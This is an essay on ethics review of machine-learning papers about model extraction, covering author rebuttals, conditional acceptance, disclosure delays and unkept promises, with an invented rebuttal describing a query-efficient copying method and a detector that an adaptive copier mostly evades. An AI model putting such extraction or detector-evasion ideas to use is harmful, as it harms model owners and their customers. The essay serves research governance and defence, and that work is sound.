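> We thank the reviewer for raising this issue and agree that the risks are real. However, distillation is already widespread, and we intend our method only for research. Companies can protect their models with rate limits and watermarks. We will expand our discussion of ethics in the final version and leave stronger defences to future work.

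The reply is polite, but it doesn't make the paper any less harmful. Distillation is widespread, but that doesn't answer the reviewer's point that the method cuts the number of answers needed by 60%. The team's intentions don't restrict anyone else. A copier can get around rate limits by spreading queries over many accounts, and a watermark can at best identify a copy after someone has made it. The reply also doesn't address the 50,000 answers, which were the most specific problem the reviewer raised and the easiest to fix.

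A strong reply might be:

> The reviewer is right that our method makes copying cheaper. On maths questions, a copy trained on 4,000 answers matched one trained on 10,000 answers to random questions, with the same starting model and pool of questions. A copier would still need a capable starting model, chips and access to the target. We tested only one target and do not know whether the saving would be as large for a stronger model. We have now tested a detector that compares batches of 50 queries with ordinary traffic. It flagged 70% of the batches our method produced and 5% of legitimate ones. When we let the copier adapt to the detector, it flagged only 20% of the copier's batches, so it would not stop a determined attacker. Only companies that run language models can use it. We sent the paper and the detector to four of them on June 1. Two replied, and one asked for 60 days to search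 its logs. We have deleted the 50,000 answers. Our code will run only on open models, and we will not publish it before July 31. We have replaced "could be misused" with: "Our method reduced the number of answers needed to copy one open model by 60%. We know of no defence that reliably stops it." The final paper will include both detector results.

The second reply is more alarming than the first because the team admits that its detector mostly fails against an attacker who knows about it. It is also far more useful because it gives the reviewer facts to argue from, though the reviewer might still think that 60 days is too short or that the method shouldn't be published at all. The team wisely doesn't explain how the copier adapted to the detector, since replies can become public.

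This reply took an extra experiment and letters to four companies, which may be more than a team can manage in a short discussion period. Authors who expect the concern should do that work before they submit.

### When authors can reject a concern

Ethics reviewers often disagree with each other, so authors needn't treat every concern as a verdict. Bengio and colleagues' figures imply that when two ethics reviewers assessed a flagged paper, both found an ethical issue in about 39% of cases and neither did in 35%. They disagreed about the remaining 26%. (If they had made their decisions at random in the same proportions, they would have disagreed about half the time.)

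Flags are even less consistent. NeurIPS sent 882 submissions to two independent committees that year. One flagged 23 papers and the other flagged 22, but they agreed on only three. Chance alone would have produced an overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags weren't random, but most depended on who reviewed the paper. Authors who receive no flag therefore can't assume their paper is harmless.

The clearest reason to reject a concern is that it misdescribes the attack. If a reviewer had written that Chen and colleagues' algorithm could copy a commercial chatbot, Chen and colleagues could have replied that their guarantee covers only networks with one hidden layer. They would still have needed to acknowledge any part of the concern that remained valid, such as the risk to owners of very simple models.

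Authors can also object when a concern applies equally to every paper in their field, but they need to show that their own paper adds little to the problem. Ethics reviewers disagree about this argument. In Liu and colleagues' data, one reviewer thought that misuse wasn't unique to a particular type of image generator and was no reason to reject the paper. Another was dissatisfied with authors who answered a complaint about how much data their model needed by replying, in effect, that every other approach has the same problem. Comparing a new extraction attack with the best existing one would make the argument much stronger.

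Sometimes a reviewer raises a valid concern but proposes a bad remedy. The reviewer might ask a team to recommend that services deliberately give some wrong answers, although the available test suggests that this harms customers more than copiers, or to remove a step needed to check the proof. The team should then concede the harm, since that is the reviewer's main point, explain why the remedy would fail, and offer a better one if they have it.

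"Our work is purely theoretical" is a sufficient reason only if the authors also name the assumption that prevents the theorem from applying to real systems and explain why they expect that to remain true.

### When a reviewer should ask for removal or delay

Ethics reviewers seldom recommend removing material from a paper. Liu and colleagues' data include six such recommendations, one of which concerned an extraction paper. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) presents a method for copying image classifiers that return only labels. A reviewer recommended removing an example attack, but Liu and colleagues don't say which one. The version now online reports that the method works on commercial services such as Amazon's.

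If such a demonstration were removed, an attacker could still apply the published method to the same service but would no longer know in advance that it works there. The service's customers wouldn't know either. Removal makes more sense for material that an attacker can use directly and that readers don't need in order to check the paper, such as the 50,000 answers in the invented example. The reviewer should name the exact item to remove and explain what attackers lose without it.

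A reviewer should ask for a delay when somebody can use the time. The most obvious case is an attack on a live service whose owner hasn't heard about it. Bengio and colleagues list inadequate disclosure of attacks on deployed systems among the common problems that ethics reviewers found in 2021. The reviewer should say who needs the time, what they would do with it and when the delay would end. A reviewer who can't answer those questions may be objecting to publication itself, and should say so.

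Reviewers who consider a change essential should ask the area chair to make acceptance conditional on it. According to Liu and colleagues, only with conditional acceptance did anyone check before acceptance that authors had followed an ethics reviewer's recommendations. In 2021, NeurIPS conditionally accepted eight papers for ethical reasons, roughly a fifth of the flagged papers it accepted, and all eight were eventually published. It rejected one other paper on ethical grounds because its authors could not realistically have made the necessary changes before the final-version deadline. An extraction paper could face the same problem if a model's owner needs 90 days to fix a flaw and the final version is due in 30. The authors could then replace the live result with one from an open model, or resubmit the paper later.

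### Promises that change nothing

Authors can agree with a reviewer without promising to change the paper. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) sorts authors' responses at ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, into categories that include conceding a point, approving a suggestion but leaving it for future work, promising a change by the final deadline, and reporting a completed change. Only the last two commit the authors to changing this paper, and a reviewer can check the change before the decision only if it is already complete.

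Authors often fail to keep specific promises too. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) cites an audit of ICLR 2025 in which authors made an average of 11.8 commitments per paper during review and left about 25% of them unfulfilled in the final version. Promised experiments were among the most common omissions. The audit covered every kind of commitment, so the rate for ethics commitments may differ.

If a conference rejects a paper, no one holds its authors to the promises they made during review. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, followed 446 papers that ICLR reviewers had flagged on ethical grounds and that the authors published or submitted elsewhere after rejection or withdrawal. Of these, 217 had no change related to the concern, 153 had mainly changes in wording, and only 76 (17%) had changes to the methods or procedures in question. The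 researchers also read 25 complete review histories and found that authors often made concessions during review that were missing from the later version.

But the 83% without such changes overstates the failure. Some flags are mistaken, as the NeurIPS figures show, and a mistaken flag requires no change. The researchers may also have missed authors who abandoned a project because of a flag. And a change in wording can be the right response to a theory paper. Under this classification, Chen and colleagues' published paragraph would count as mainly a change in wording, but they had no experiment to redesign and no data to withhold. A change only in wording would be much more worrying for an attack on a commercial model.

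Promises of future work are the least dependable. In *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026) used language models to trace 72,070 such statements from papers on language processing. They estimate that later papers took up about half of them at least in part, or about 37% by a stricter standard. The original authors wrote only 5.3% of the follow-ups, so they returned to fewer than 3% of their own suggestions. Matching authors by name misses some cases, but the true share would have to be many times higher for "we leave defences to future work" to be a reliable commitment. Of the 14 themes in the study, defence against attacks had the lowest rate of follow-up, at 37.3%.

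A reviewer can test a promise by asking what someone with only the final paper could check. These examples are invented.

| Promise | What a reader could check |
| --- | --- |
| "We will discuss the ethical implications in more depth." | Only that there is some extra text |
| "We will release our code responsibly." | Nothing, unless the authors define "responsibly" |
| "We will explore defences in future work." | Nothing |
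| "We will release code that runs only on open models, and none of the answers we collected." | Both parts |
| "We will report the date we told the owner and what the owner changed." | Whether the paper contains both, and the owner can confirm them |

If a promise fails this test, the reviewer can ask what sentence the authors plan to add or which file they plan to remove. Authors who mean to keep the promise should be able to answer easily.

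Nishi and colleagues would also require authors to tell the next conference, in confidence, about any earlier ethics flags and whether they changed the research or dispute the concern. The new conference could then ask an independent ethics reviewer to assess the concern, without revealing the earlier review to the paper's other reviewers or area chair. Authors would have to disclose mistaken flags too, which is a real drawback when ethics reviewers disagree so often, though letting authors record their objections would reduce it. Until conferences adopt such a rule, researchers whose extraction paper was rejected can voluntarily keep their earlier promises by making the changes before they post the paper online or resubmit it.
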